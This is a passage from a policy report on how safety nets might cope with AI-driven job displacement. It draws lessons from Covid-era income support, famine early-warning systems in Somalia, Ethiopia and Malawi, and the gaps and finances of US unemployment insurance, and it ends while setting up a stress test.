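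Other countries were faster than Britain. Eight of the nine that the National Audit Office compared with it already had a scheme they could adapt, such as Germany's *Kurzarbeit*. Britain had planned for a pandemic's medical effects but not its economic ones, so its officials borrowed ideas from Germany.

According to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022), the furlough scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of £68.9 billion. UK unemployment peaked at just over 5 percent, half of what the government's official forecaster had predicted in July 2020. In the United States, it had jumped from 4.4 to 14.8 percent in one month. The two rates are not a fair measure of the damage, because a furloughed waiter and a laid-off one were both at home on public money, although the furloughed waiter still had an employer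 to go back to.

A separate scheme for the self-employed opened on 13 May and paid 2.9 million people, but only those who had already filed a tax return showing their profits could claim. Across both schemes, as many as 2.9 million people did not qualify, though not all of them needed help. About 200,000 had become self-employed too recently to have filed a return, and about 400,000 were contractors moving between short jobs. Another 700,000 ran their own companies and paid themselves partly in dividends, which the tax authority could not tell apart from ordinary investment income. The government also deliberately excluded others, such as people with self-employed profits above £50,000.

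Error and fraud cost an estimated £4.5 billion (range £3.2 billion to £6.3 billion) across the two schemes, or 4.6 percent of spending. Organised crime probably accounted for little of it. The main problem was employers who claimed for staff and had them work anyway, which payroll records could not reveal. In a survey for the National Audit Office, 9 percent of furloughed employees admitted they had worked at their employer's request.

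The United States was also quick when it relied on tax records. The CARES Act included one-off payments of up to $1,200 per adult, and the first deposits reached bank accounts around 11 April 2020, about two weeks after the law passed. A similar rebate in 2008 had taken nearly eleven weeks. People who had not filed a tax return, including many of the poorest, often had to register first.

### Togo's Novissi programme

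Togo, in West Africa, had no payroll records for most workers and no register of poor households. Its government launched a cash programme called Novissi on 8 April 2020, a week after declaring a state of emergency. The programme first covered informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé.

A market trader could apply to Novissi by dialling a short code on a basic phone and entering her voter card number. The government's recently updated electoral register listed each voter's home district and occupation. If the trader qualified, the first payment usually arrived in her mobile-money account within minutes. Women received about $20 a month and men slightly less. Novissi eventually reached more than 800,000 people in a country of about 8 million.

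The electoral register was less useful in the countryside, where most people are farmers and the government could afford to help only the poorest. Researchers working with the charity GiveDirectly used satellite images to identify the 100 poorest districts. They then surveyed several thousand people about their spending and trained a computer model to predict spending from phone use, such as how often people made calls. The model estimated the spending of other phone users in those districts, and the programme paid those with the lowest estimates.

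Emily Aiken and colleagues, who helped to design the phone method, measured how often it wrongly excluded poor people from payments. In *Nature* in 2022 they reported that it made 4 to 21 percent fewer such errors than if the government had chosen recipients by location alone. They estimated that it made 9 to 35 percent more errors than selection from a complete register of households' circumstances, which Togo did not have. It also missed people without a phone.

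Novissi shows that a government can deliver cash quickly without a modern benefits office if it has a reliable list of people and a way to send them money. But the rural model was trained to find poor people. A recently displaced office worker may keep the same phone and call the same people for months, so phone data would probably be a bad way to detect a new loss of income.

### Effects on poverty and spending

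The US poverty rate fell by 2.6 percentage points in 2020, to 9.1 percent, on the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts taxes and most government help. That was the lowest rate since the Bureau began publishing the measure. The official rate, which leaves out the one-off relief payments, rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent. The Bureau calculated that those payments kept 11.7 million people out of poverty and that unemployment insurance kept out 5.5 million. The figures cover a whole year, so they may not show months in which a family had no money for rent.

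Researchers at the JPMorgan Chase Institute followed the bank accounts of people who lost their jobs in spring 2020. Those who soon received benefits, including the extra $600, spent about 10 percent more than before, while those who faced a long wait cut their spending by about 20 percent. In research that Boesch and colleagues cite, each additional week between the last pay cheque and the first benefit was associated with a 2.25 percent fall in household spending. At that rate, a month's delay would mean a fall of roughly 9 percent, even though most of these households would eventually receive the money.

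### Which of the conditions would hold for AI displacement

NELP describes the pandemic as a recent test of whether unemployment insurance can respond to mass displacement. Delivering aid was a severe test for governments, but it was easy for them to recognize the need and decide to act because the shock was sudden and visible, few people blamed the unemployed for it, most expected it to pass, and governments could borrow cheaply.

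AI displacement is unlikely to be as sudden as the pandemic layoffs. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI displaces 6.3 million people a year, about as many as filed claims in the worst week of 2020. If all of them claimed benefits, they would add about 120,000 claims a week to the roughly 210,000 that states received each week in 2019. An increase of nearly 60 percent would strain badly run offices, but it is far less than the thirtyfold rise of April 2020, and states would have more time to hire and train staff. The payment backlogs of 2020 are therefore a poor guide to gradual AI displacement, though they would be more relevant if employers automated many jobs at once in a recession.

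The visibility of the damage probably did more than anything else to speed up the political response. In March 2020 every member of Congress could see closed restaurants at home, and the cause was obvious. In 2008, when the early signs of recession were open to interpretation, extending unemployment benefits took almost six months. The pandemic was also a much larger shock, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of visibility. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found better evidence in American responses to about 5,000 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. Disasters were less likely to receive aid if they happened during the Olympic Games or other big news events, which were unrelated to how badly people needed help.

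Visible job losses do not guarantee a quick response, as people in Britain's mining villages found, and losses caused by AI would usually be harder to see. A firm that stops replacing clerks who leave makes no announcement, and a laid-off clerk may not know whether AI was the reason. Public attention can also fade before the problem is solved. Gimbel writes in The Argument that stories about late unemployment insurance payments disappeared because fewer people were relying on the system, not because it worked well. A sudden wave of AI layoffs would therefore strain benefit offices more than a slow one, but it would also give Congress a stronger reason to act.

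The comparison is less clear on blame. A translator who loses her job to AI is no more at fault than a waiter whose restaurant closed in 2020. But governments had ordered many of the closures that year and wanted people to stay at home, so Congress let states drop the requirement to look for work. Officials would want workers displaced by AI to look for work and retrain, and critics such as Gramm and Solon would object to paying them for long periods without that condition. People would also have companies to blame, which might create support for taxing those companies, but an argument over who should pay could delay help.

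The expectation that the crisis would pass is the condition of pandemic relief least likely to hold for AI-driven job losses. It made expensive programmes easier to accept, because each had an end date, and it was the reason for paying employers to keep idle staff. After Britain's furlough scheme closed in September 2021, official forecasters attributed only 2.6 percent of job moves to its withdrawal, since most businesses had reopened and needed their workers. Boesch and colleagues warn that subsidising shorter hours is less useful when demand for certain workers has fallen permanently, because it only delays layoffs and keeps people from moving to other firms. For example, a furloughed translator whose agency now uses AI would have no job to return to.

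Congress also became much slower once the emergency was familiar. It created the extra $600 a week about two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. When that money ran out in late July, unemployment was still above 10 percent, but Congress took five months to agree on a replacement. In the meantime, the president used disaster funds to pay an extra $300 or $400 a week for six weeks. Long-term displacement would require Congress to renew support repeatedly or make it permanent, and the first vote in March 2020 is weak evidence that it would.

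Borrowing was also unusually cheap. For most of 2020 the federal government could borrow for ten years at less than 1 percent interest, but in 2025 it paid more than 4 percent on average. The Labor Department's auditors estimated the total cost of pandemic unemployment benefits at $872.5 billion. Annual interest on that amount would be less than $9 billion at 1 percent and about $35 billion at 4 percent. If AI made the economy much larger, the extra tax revenue would help pay for benefits, but the government might have to pay them for years before that revenue arrived.

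## What food crises show about warnings and delayed aid

Governments could not overlook the job losses of March 2020, but the effects of a drought build more slowly. Crops fail, food prices rise and families sell their animals over several months, so specialists can often forecast severe hunger before most of its victims die. Governments and aid agencies have decades of experience with these forecasts, so food crises are a good test of whether earlier warning leads to earlier aid.

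### Famine as lost buying power

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve when food is available because they have lost the means to obtain it. He used "entitlement" to mean the goods a person can get with what they own, earn or have a legal claim to. Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply during the famine of 1943 was only about 5 percent below the recent average, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Some historians think Sen relied on unreliable harvest figures and that the shortage was larger.

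Suppose a labourer's daily wage buys 7 kilograms of grain and she works 20 days a month. She can buy 140 kilograms, and her family of five needs about 90. If the price of grain doubles, her wages buy only 70 kilograms. If a drought also halves her days of work, her wages buy only 35, even though the market still has grain to sell.

Workers displaced by AI could face a milder version of this problem. The economy might produce more than ever while they could afford less of it. Sen thought rich countries with mass unemployment avoided famine because social security guaranteed people a minimum income, not because the average person was rich. He considered a society most vulnerable when many people had come to depend on wages but the state did not yet insure them. Freelancers without unemployment insurance are in a similar position, although losing their income would rarely threaten their lives.

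### Somalia in 2010 and 2011

Forecasters gave ample warning of the 2011 famine in southern Somalia. In the year before it, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and the United Nations' food security unit for Somalia issued 78 bulletins and held more than 50 briefings. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) compares these warnings with the money donors gave to the UN's appeal for Somalia. The dates for deaths in the table come from *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013).

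| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | Forecasters begin almost a year of warnings |
| October 2010 | Deaths rise above their usual level |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET warns of possible famine if the April–June rains fail |
| May 2011 | Deaths above the usual level exceed 20,000 a month |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two regions; funding for the appeal stands at $309 million |
| 20 August 2011 | Funding reaches $625 million |
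| April 2012 | Deaths return roughly to their usual level |

Donors gave more in the month after the declaration than in the seven months before it. Before the declaration, aid agencies had not raised the amount they were asking for either.

Checchi and Robinson combined about 200 household surveys with a statistical model for the places and months that the surveys missed. They estimated that 258,000 more people died than would have without the crisis, about half of them children under five. Under other assumptions about the usual death rate, the estimate was as low as 143,000. According to the Global Report on Food Crises' *Timely action saves lives and money* (2023), 43 percent of the deaths, or about 110,000, came before conditions met the formal criteria for famine. Monthly deaths had probably peaked by the time the UN declared famine, according to *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis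 lived through the crisis.

Earlier funding would not have saved everyone. The armed Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of the area and had banned the World Food Programme and most large charities. American anti-terrorism laws also discouraged aid that the group might seize. But Checchi and Robinson's findings give good reason to think that earlier aid would have helped. Food had also become hard to afford in 2008, but aid agencies were still present in most areas then, and surveys showed no rise in death rates. In their model, death rates were highest where there was no food aid and a day's wage bought less than 10,000 calories of grain, too little to feed a family of five. The two conditions together were associated with more deaths than the sum of their separate effects.

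### Why donors waited

Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and forecasters, and concluded that their incentives favoured delay. An official who funds relief early has visibly wasted public money if no famine follows, whereas one who waits shares the blame for any famine with many other organisations.

Suppose forecasters see a 40 percent chance of famine. Early aid would cost $100 million and, if the famine came, would save $400 million in later relief. The expected saving is $160 million, so the government should pay now, even without counting the lives saved. Yet six times out of ten, the official who approved the aid would have to defend spending $100 million on a famine that did not happen.

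Some delays had more mundane causes. Local staff at one agency were slow to raise the alarm because they thought an emergency response would put them over budget, and they didn't know the agency could cover the cost. Others emailed warnings to headquarters and considered the job done. Governments had invested heavily in better forecasts, but Bailey argues that forecasts can't fix a system in which nobody is responsible for acting on them.

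### The faster response of 2017

Rains failed again in 2016, and this time aid began earlier. Concern's *How a rapid response helped to avert famine in Somalia this year* describes how a group that includes the charity began paying $30 a month to each of 803 of the poorest households in one region in June 2016. In November, when the next rains also seemed to be failing, Concern raised the payment to $50 and doubled the number of households. The first payments cost only about $24,000 a month in total and would have helped poor families even if the later rains had been good.

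Larger donors also moved sooner, providing $1.1 billion after analysts warned of a risk of famine in 2017. Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf (2019), in *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia*, attribute this to memories of the 2011 famine, better coordination and funding that agencies could redirect as conditions changed. People they interviewed still thought large-scale help had started late.

Somalia avoided famine, but *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimates 79,600 excess deaths between 2017 and 2019, less than a third of the number in 2010–12. Earlier aid probably explains part of the difference, but the drought and agencies' access to people in need also differed, and the estimates use different methods.

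The improvement was fragile. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* describes how donors ignored more than a year of warnings before the next drought became severe. Ouchtar and colleagues estimate a further 71,100 excess deaths between January 2022 and June 2024.

### How the five phases work

Analysts rate the severity of food crises using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, which began in Somalia in 2004.

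| Phase | A typical household |
|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Can afford food and other essentials |
| 2. Stressed | Has just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3. Crisis | Goes short of food, or sells tools or animals it needs to earn a living |
| 4. Emergency | Has large food shortages, or sells its land or last breeding animal |
| 5. Catastrophe or famine | Has almost no food and faces starvation |

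Analysts classify a whole area as in famine when it meets three conditions. At least a fifth of households must face an extreme lack of food, about a third of children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000, or four young children in every 10,000, must be dying each day from hunger or from hunger combined with disease. In a region of a million people, the threshold for the whole population is 200 deaths a day. At sub-Saharan Africa's average death rate in 2010, the same region would have about 37 deaths a day from all causes.

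People usually die some time after they run short of food, so waiting for the top phase delays the response. *Rethinking current famine classification*, by De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, notes that rations in the occupied Netherlands in 1944 fell below subsistence three months before deaths rose. It also argues that the same death-rate threshold is much harder to reach in some places than others. Deaths other than from injuries would have had to rise more than twentyfold in Gaza, where the usual death rate was very low, but only six- or sevenfold in rural Somalia.

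The classification does not require anyone to wait for a famine declaration, since phase 3 already calls for urgent action. Analysts can also project a famine when it is the most likely outcome, or issue a separate "risk of famine" statement when it is less likely but has a realistic chance of happening (IPC, 2025). In Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives*, Emily Farr of Oxfam said that donors, not the classification, were too slow. Evidence from Somalia supports her view, because donors had forecasts throughout the year before the declaration. But an official label gives donors a convenient reason to wait, and governments may use an official definition of an unemployment crisis in the same way.

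### Ethiopia's standing programme

Governments can shorten the delay by arranging the money and the list of recipients before a drought. Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme has done this since 2005. It gives regular cash or food to millions of rural people who run short of food in most years, usually in return for work on projects such as terraces and roads. In its early years, the programme kept a contingency budget equal to 20 percent of its basic cost. District officials could spend a quarter of this budget, and regional governments controlled the rest. For larger droughts, the national government could also draw on money that donors had promised in advance.

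Ethiopia used this second source in 2011, during the same drought that led to famine in Somalia. The government extended payments for 6.5 million existing recipients and added 3.1 million people for up to three months. The World Bank reported that help arrived in about two months instead of the usual eight. The prepared funds shortened the delivery lag more than the decision lag. The two months began only when officials decided to act, in August or September, and Bailey counts Ethiopia among the countries where early warnings led to too little early action.

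The reserves were also too small for the next major drought. In 2016, 10.2 million Ethiopians needed emergency food in addition to the programme's roughly 8 million regular recipients, and the government had to appeal to donors again.

There is some evidence that aid arranged in advance saves money. The Global Report on Food Crises cites a 2020 study that estimated the programme and humanitarian aid together saved $859 million in one year through lower relief costs and smaller losses of income and livestock. The figure does not show how much the contingency funds contributed.

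### Malawi's drought insurance

Index insurance is also meant to remove the decision lag. The insurer pays when a measurement agreed on in advance, such as rainfall, crosses a set level, and does not assess each farmer's losses.

In 2015 the government of Malawi paid $4.7 million for a policy from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by the African Union. The insurer's model used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether maize had received enough water, how many people a shortage would affect, and what it would cost to help them. The payment rule was roughly:

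payout = agreed share × (modelled cost of relief − $58.6 million), up to $30 million

The threshold corresponded to about 1.4 million people affected, or $42 each.

A severe drought followed, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016. A month later, the government, the UN and charities estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, so the insurer paid nothing. The model also placed those people in the central region, although the south was worst hit.

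The main error was that the model assumed maize varieties that take 120 to 140 days to ripen, when many farmers had switched to one that takes 90. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Drought* (2016) reports the insurer's explanation that the rains that year were especially bad for the faster crop. After the model was corrected for the type of maize, the estimate rose to about 2 million people, and the insurer agreed to pay $8.1 million. The government received the money in January 2017, although its plans had assumed a payout in May 2016. Relief cost about $395 million in total, so even the maximum payout of $30 million would have covered less than a tenth of it.

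Insurers use the term "basis risk" for a mismatch between the index and the actual loss. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed crises but increases payments when nobody needs help. In Malawi, no reasonable threshold would have worked, because the first estimate was below 2 percent of the level required. In *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid, Reeves (2017) notes that the model also did not allow for rising food prices, which are central to Sen's account of famine, or for families already weakened by the previous year's floods. An earlier Malawian policy had never paid out because it used average rainfall for the whole country, so rain in one region hid drought in another.

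Reeves also criticises the lack of an agreed way to review a refusal. A review could correct obvious errors, but it would bring back some of the bargaining that a fixed rule is meant to prevent. Germany, one of the insurer's main funders, opposed setting a precedent for renegotiating payouts.

Index-based aid can still work. In August 2024, Malawi received $11.2 million after another drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024). But a rule based on past behaviour can fail when people change what they do. Unemployment-benefit triggers designed around past recessions could similarly miss displaced workers who stop looking for jobs.

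### The shutdown and return of FEWS NET

In early 2025 President Donald Trump's administration froze foreign aid. FEWS NET stopped work for about six months, and its website and data went offline. The UN-led IPC continued, but the famine researcher Alex de Waal told Michigan Public (2025) that FEWS NET had been faster, more rigorous and, until recently, less political than the IPC. Sudan's government, for example, had stopped cooperating with the UN system in 2024.

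FEWS NET gradually resumed work in mid-2025 and moved from the US aid agency to the State Department. It is still running, but its coverage has gaps. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that it had published nothing on Gaza since the autumn of 2025 and had paused its reports on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen during the summer of 2026. On 31 August the State Department said reporting on those three countries would resume in September.

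Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official, suspects that the administration did not want its own forecasters documenting the effects of its aid cuts. The State Department says coverage has always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. The pause came as about 6.5 million Somalis faced acute food shortages. The United States had frozen nearly all humanitarian aid to the country in January, and the World Food Programme had gone from feeding about 2 million people a month to feeding 350,000. Somalia also had too little aid in 2011, despite good warnings, but in the summer of 2026 it was short of warnings as well.

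### How far the comparison with job displacement holds

Food crises are easier to measure than AI displacement. Surveyors can weigh children, record grain prices and ask families about recent deaths, and analysts broadly agree on which results are alarming. Governments have no comparable scale for displacement, and their labour statistics rarely show whether AI caused a job loss. Displacement is also harder to forecast, because nobody has seen a large wave of it against which to test forecasting methods. In Somalia, which has two rainy seasons a year and has had four major droughts since 2008, forecasters can check their methods against earlier crises.

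Better labour statistics would help, but Somalia suggests they would not be enough. Donors waited despite detailed warnings about a familiar danger, and politicians could more easily justify waiting when experts disagree about whether a danger exists.

The remedy is also clearer in a food crisis. Food, cash and treatment for malnourished children can help within weeks, and the need usually falls when harvests recover. Cash can also replace a displaced worker's income, but it cannot give her a new occupation. Paying benefits early is therefore less risky than starting retraining early, because retraining requires officials to guess which jobs will last.

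Unlike Somali families in 2011, many displaced workers are already entitled by law to unemployment insurance. The comparison with Somalia is closer for freelancers and people whose benefits have run out.

Displaced workers in democracies can also vote. Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid famine because their governments fear bad publicity and losing elections. But he pointed out that India has avoided major famines since independence while tolerating widespread chronic hunger, which attracts much less attention. If employers displace workers a few at a time, the workers' losses may be just as easy for politicians to ignore.

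## Where the safety net would fail first

A displaced American worker has to qualify for unemployment insurance, apply, wait for a decision, and live on the benefit until she finds a job or the money stops. People drop out at every stage, even when unemployment is low. According to NELP (2026), 1.85 million people were receiving state benefits at the end of February 2026, while 7.57 million were unemployed, a ratio of about one to four.

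### Who qualifies

Most unemployed Americans have not lost a job, so unemployment insurance generally does not cover them. In November 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.6 million unemployed people returning to the labour market and 0.8 million looking for their first job.

AI could increase the number of unemployed people without benefits even if nobody is laid off, since graduates who can't find a job usually don't qualify. Young people who have worked rarely receive benefits either. In 2022, only 3 percent of unemployed 16- to 24-year-olds who had held a job in the past year had received any.

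Most freelancers have had no unemployment coverage since Pandemic Unemployment Assistance ended in 2021. Employees can also lose their claim by accepting a voluntary buyout, which some states treat as quitting. A quarter of applicants report that their employer tried to contest their claim, according to Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University, quoted in *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026).

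State rules affect how much the number of people on benefits rises when unemployment does. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent during 2025, yet NELP found that 12.8 percent fewer people there were receiving benefits a year later. In Oregon, where unemployment increased by the same amount, the number of recipients rose by 17.9 percent.

### Who applies

In 2022, only 26 percent of unemployed people who had worked in the previous 12 months had applied for unemployment benefits, and only 14 percent had received any, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023). Among those who had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 37 percent had applied and 22 percent had received benefits.

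Of those who had not applied for unemployment insurance, 55 percent thought they did not qualify, usually because of how they had left their job or because the insurance did not cover their work. Another 17 percent expected to start a job soon. About 5 percent did not need the money or want the hassle, 3 percent did not know about the insurance or how to apply, and 1.5 percent had trouble with the application.

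The survey did not check whether people who thought they were ineligible for unemployment benefits were right. Hertel-Fernandez says many believe that quitting always disqualifies them, although states make exceptions for reasons such as harassment. Unions help members with such questions. Among unemployed people from unionised jobs, 57 percent had applied, compared with 24 percent of other unemployed people.

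It is unclear whether office workers would be more likely to apply. In the Bureau's survey, 23 percent of unemployed graduates aged 25 and over had applied, compared with 36 percent of people whose education ended with high school. Hertel-Fernandez's research found instead that better-educated and better-paid workers are more likely to apply. Employers were hiring quickly in 2022, so many graduates may have expected a new job before the first payment arrived.

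More people would probably apply in a long slump. In the same survey, 19 percent of those unemployed for less than five weeks had applied, compared with 37 percent of those unemployed for 15 to 26 weeks.

### How long a decision takes

In 2025, states on average made about 83 percent of first unemployment benefit payments on time, below the federal target of 87 percent, even though unemployment was only a little above 4 percent. The 83 percent figure comes from Citizen Portal's *Delaware labor officials say backlog fell to about 1,999*, a machine-written summary of a legislative hearing.

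Some large states did much worse. New York paid 64 percent of eligible people within three weeks in the first half of the year (Rock 2025, *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’*). Massachusetts paid only 49 percent within five weeks in October, though this improved to almost 74 percent by December (CommonWealth Beacon 2026). Michigan met the federal target with 89 percent, but about 21 percent of its payments were incorrect, more than double the federal limit (Moody on the Market, *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*).

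Simple unemployment claims move quickly, but when a claim raises a question about eligibility, staff have to review it by hand and may write to the claimant for more information, as the North Carolina State Auditor describes. The U.S. Department of Labor expects states to settle 80 percent of these questions within 21 days. A claim from a laid-off consultant with severance pay and some freelance income raises more of them than a claim from a warehouse worker whose site has closed.

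States have few spare staff for such reviews when unemployment is low. Administrators in eight states, interviewed for *Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study* (Needels, Hock and colleagues, 2026), said they run lean operations in good years and then struggle to absorb both the claims and the extra money when a recession starts. In the budget data from 2002 to 2023, federal funding tended to fall short of costs between recessions and exceed them during recessions.

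The basic grant for state administration has stayed at $2.76 billion since 2025, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests the same amount. States would get more only if the department projected that an average of over 3.075 million people would claim benefits each week during the year, about 50% more than now. The budget would also end the separate $675 million grant for the Employment Service, the job-placement agency that Evermore wants to restore, and merge its work into a broader training grant.

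Old software is a less certain cause of delay. In 2023 GAO found that states were replacing systems between 7 and about 50 years old. Hawaii still processes unemployment benefits on a mainframe over 50 years old. *ETS Mainframe Modernization Madness* (2026), from the governor's office, calls the mainframe expensive to maintain but able to handle sudden peaks in demand. Needels and colleagues found that states that spent a larger share of their budgets on technology did not consistently perform better. Old systems probably cause the most trouble when Congress changes the rules, as happened in the pandemic.

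Much of the work to improve state unemployment systems has stopped. Congress provided $2 billion for it in 2021 and halved the money in 2023, and according to Evermore, the Trump administration took back funds in 2025 that states had already received. Route Fifty's *Feds cancel unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025) reports that states had completed more than 225 projects by then. Technology projects were slower to spend their $204 million share, according to Axios' *White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems* (2025), so the late cancellation affected them most. An official told Wisconsin Watch (2025) that Wisconsin had spent slightly over half of its $29 million when it had to pause seven unfinished projects.

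### How much the benefit replaces, and for how long

States cap weekly unemployment benefits, so high earners recover a smaller share of their pay. The cap is $235 in Mississippi and $1,152 in Washington state. An analyst who earned $120,000 a year, or about $2,300 a week, would get 10 percent of her former pay in Mississippi and 50 percent in Washington. Benefits were originally meant to replace half of a worker's wages, but Hertel-Fernandez says the share in many states is now closer to 30 percent or less. In NELP's *Unemployed Worker Study 2025*, one in five applicants called the benefits inadequate.

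Many people use up their unemployment benefits even when the labour market is calm. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* projected that 5.8 million people would start receiving regular state benefits in the 2026 fiscal year and 2.0 million would use them up, about one for every three who started.

### Health insurance and food aid

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a layoff often ends their coverage as well as their pay. A federal law, COBRA, generally lets them keep the employer's plan for 18 months if they pay the full cost. Based on 2025 prices surveyed by KFF, a health research organisation, that is about $790 a month for one person and $2,300 for a family. The average unemployment benefit is $465 a week, or about $2,000 a month.

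Subsidies make private insurance cheaper for people with low incomes, but the amount depends on income over the whole year. An unmarried analyst who earns $90,000 before losing her job in October has earned too much to get any help that year. Extra subsidies introduced in 2021 would have limited her costs, but they expired at the end of 2025.

Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, bases eligibility on current monthly income. In the 40 states that have extended it to most poor adults, the limit for a single person is roughly $1,800 a month, slightly less than the average unemployment benefit. A laid-off worker receiving that benefit could qualify once it ends. But under a law Congress passed in July 2025, these states must generally start requiring such adults to work, study, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month by January 2027, and looking for a job does not count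 on its own.

The same law tightened SNAP, the federal food aid programme, which pays a single person up to about $300 a month. Adults who do not work or train for 80 hours a month can generally receive SNAP for only three months in three years. Congress extended this limit to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. People receiving unemployment insurance are exempt, so their three months start when the insurance payments end.

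Both programmes allow exceptions where jobs are scarce. A state can ask to suspend the SNAP limit in an area with unemployment above 10 percent, and the Medicaid requirement in a county where unemployment reaches 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate. These exceptions could help after a sudden wave of layoffs. They would do little where AI displaces people slowly, or where displaced workers stop looking for jobs and are no longer counted as unemployed.

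### State trust funds

Each state's trust fund is supposed to build up in good years and pay out in recessions. The federal government recommends a minimum reserve, which it measures as follows:

solvency level = (fund balance ÷ one year's wages) ÷ (benefits ÷ wages, averaged over the three costliest of the past 20 years)

A solvency level of 1 means a state's fund could pay a year of recession-level benefits without collecting any tax. At the start of 2026, Colorado's fund equalled 0.55 percent of annual wages, while benefits in its costliest years averaged 1.36 percent. Its solvency level was therefore 0.40, enough for about five months of those benefits.

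The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026) shows that 18 of 53 states and territories had the recommended amount in their trust funds, down from 31 before the pandemic. Twelve had less than half that amount. Together the funds held $75.3 billion, but one state's fund cannot pay another state's claims. California had almost nothing in its fund and owed the federal government $21.4 billion.

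Wisconsin's fund is the largest it has ever been, but the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026) does not expect it to meet the standard by 2028, because higher wages raise the amount required. Massachusetts's fund pays out more than it takes in, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *Now is the Time* (2026), and the state also has to repay about $2 billion in pandemic funds that it overdrew.

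Unemployment tax revenue is low partly because many states tax only a small part of each worker's pay. California employers pay at most 6.2 percent of the first $7,000, or $434 a year per worker. A programmer who loses her job there can receive $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700. An employer paying the maximum tax would take about 27 years to contribute that much for her. The Niskanen Center argues that states could reduce the risk of insolvency by tying the taxable amount to average wages.

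A state with an empty fund can keep paying benefits with a federal loan, but borrowing adds costs later. California owed $628 million in interest for 2025, and states cannot pay that interest out of their unemployment taxes. If a state does not repay its loan within about two years, the federal government also raises the federal unemployment tax on the state's employers each year. For 2025, California's employers owed $126 per worker, three times the usual $42. After a large shock, many states would face such increases just as they wanted firms to start hiring. After the Great Recession, many states responded to their debts by cutting benefits.

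### Public revenue that depends on wages

General taxation funds most other support for displaced workers, and it also relies heavily on pay. In 2025 individual income taxes supplied about half of federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third and corporate income taxes less than a tenth. If AI lowers the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers), governments will collect less from wages while more people need help.

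The size of the loss depends on the difference between tax rates:

revenue = national income × (*w* × *s* + *c* × (1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the labour share, *w* is the average tax rate on wages and *c* is the rate on profits and other income from capital. If *w* is 30 percent, *c* is 15 percent and the labour share is 60 percent, the government collects 24 percent of national income. If the labour share drops to 50 percent, the government collects 22.5 percent, a sixteenth less.

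Growth could make up for this. With these rates, the 8.3 percent rise in output in Anthropic's substantial scenario would keep revenue from falling as long as the labour share stayed above 48 percent. In the extreme scenario, where output rises 32.4 percent, the labour share could drop to 21 percent before revenue fell. Total revenue is therefore most at risk if AI displaces workers without raising output much, or if the layoffs come years before the growth.

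Programmes with their own payroll tax are more exposed, because higher profits add nothing to their funds. They include unemployment insurance, Social Security pensions and disability insurance, which together supported many of the workers displaced by Chinese imports.

States are less able than the federal government to wait for economic growth to restore revenue. Nearly all of them must balance their operating budgets, so when income and sales tax revenue falls, they have to draw on reserves, raise taxes or cut spending. A 2025 federal law adds to their costs by raising their share of SNAP's administrative costs from half to three quarters starting in October 2026. A year later, states with high payment error rates must also begin paying part of the benefits.

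Taxes on capital or consumption could replace the lost revenue. In the example above, the government could recover the missing 1.5 percent of national income by raising the tax on capital from 15 to 18 percent. If people spend about 80 percent of national income, a consumption tax of roughly 2 percent would raise a similar amount.

A capital tax would fall on those who gain most from automation, but it could raise little revenue during the years when firms are investing most heavily in AI. Companies can deduct the cost of new equipment immediately and move some profits abroad, and shareholders usually pay tax on their gains only when they sell.

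Consumption is harder to move abroad and falls less than wages when people lose their jobs. But unemployed people would pay a consumption tax too, so the government would have to return some of the money through higher benefits. The United States has no national consumption tax and would need time to set one up. Either change would require Congress to act well before the money was needed.

### A stress test: 10 percent unemployment within a year

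Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 10 percent over twelve months. The starting point is November 2026, when J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) gives 6.9 million unemployed. The test makes these assumptions:

1. AI displaces 1.27 million people a month, or 15 million over the year, on top of ordinary layoffs. Each month 8 percent of those still out of work find jobs, and nobody leaves the labour force. About 10 million are still unemployed at the end.
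2. Seventy percent of displaced workers apply for unemployment insurance and 70 percent of applicants receive it. Both shares are higher than in 2022, because layoffs are easier to approve than other claims and people apply more when jobs are scarce.
3. Recipients get the average $465 a week for up to 26 weeks, and Congress adds nothing.
4. States now receive about 213,000 new claims a week and can process 25 percent more. After three months, new staff raise the limit to 500,000.
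5. Trust funds start with their January 2026 balances. Job losses and benefit costs match the national average in every state, and taxes continue to cover ordinary claims.

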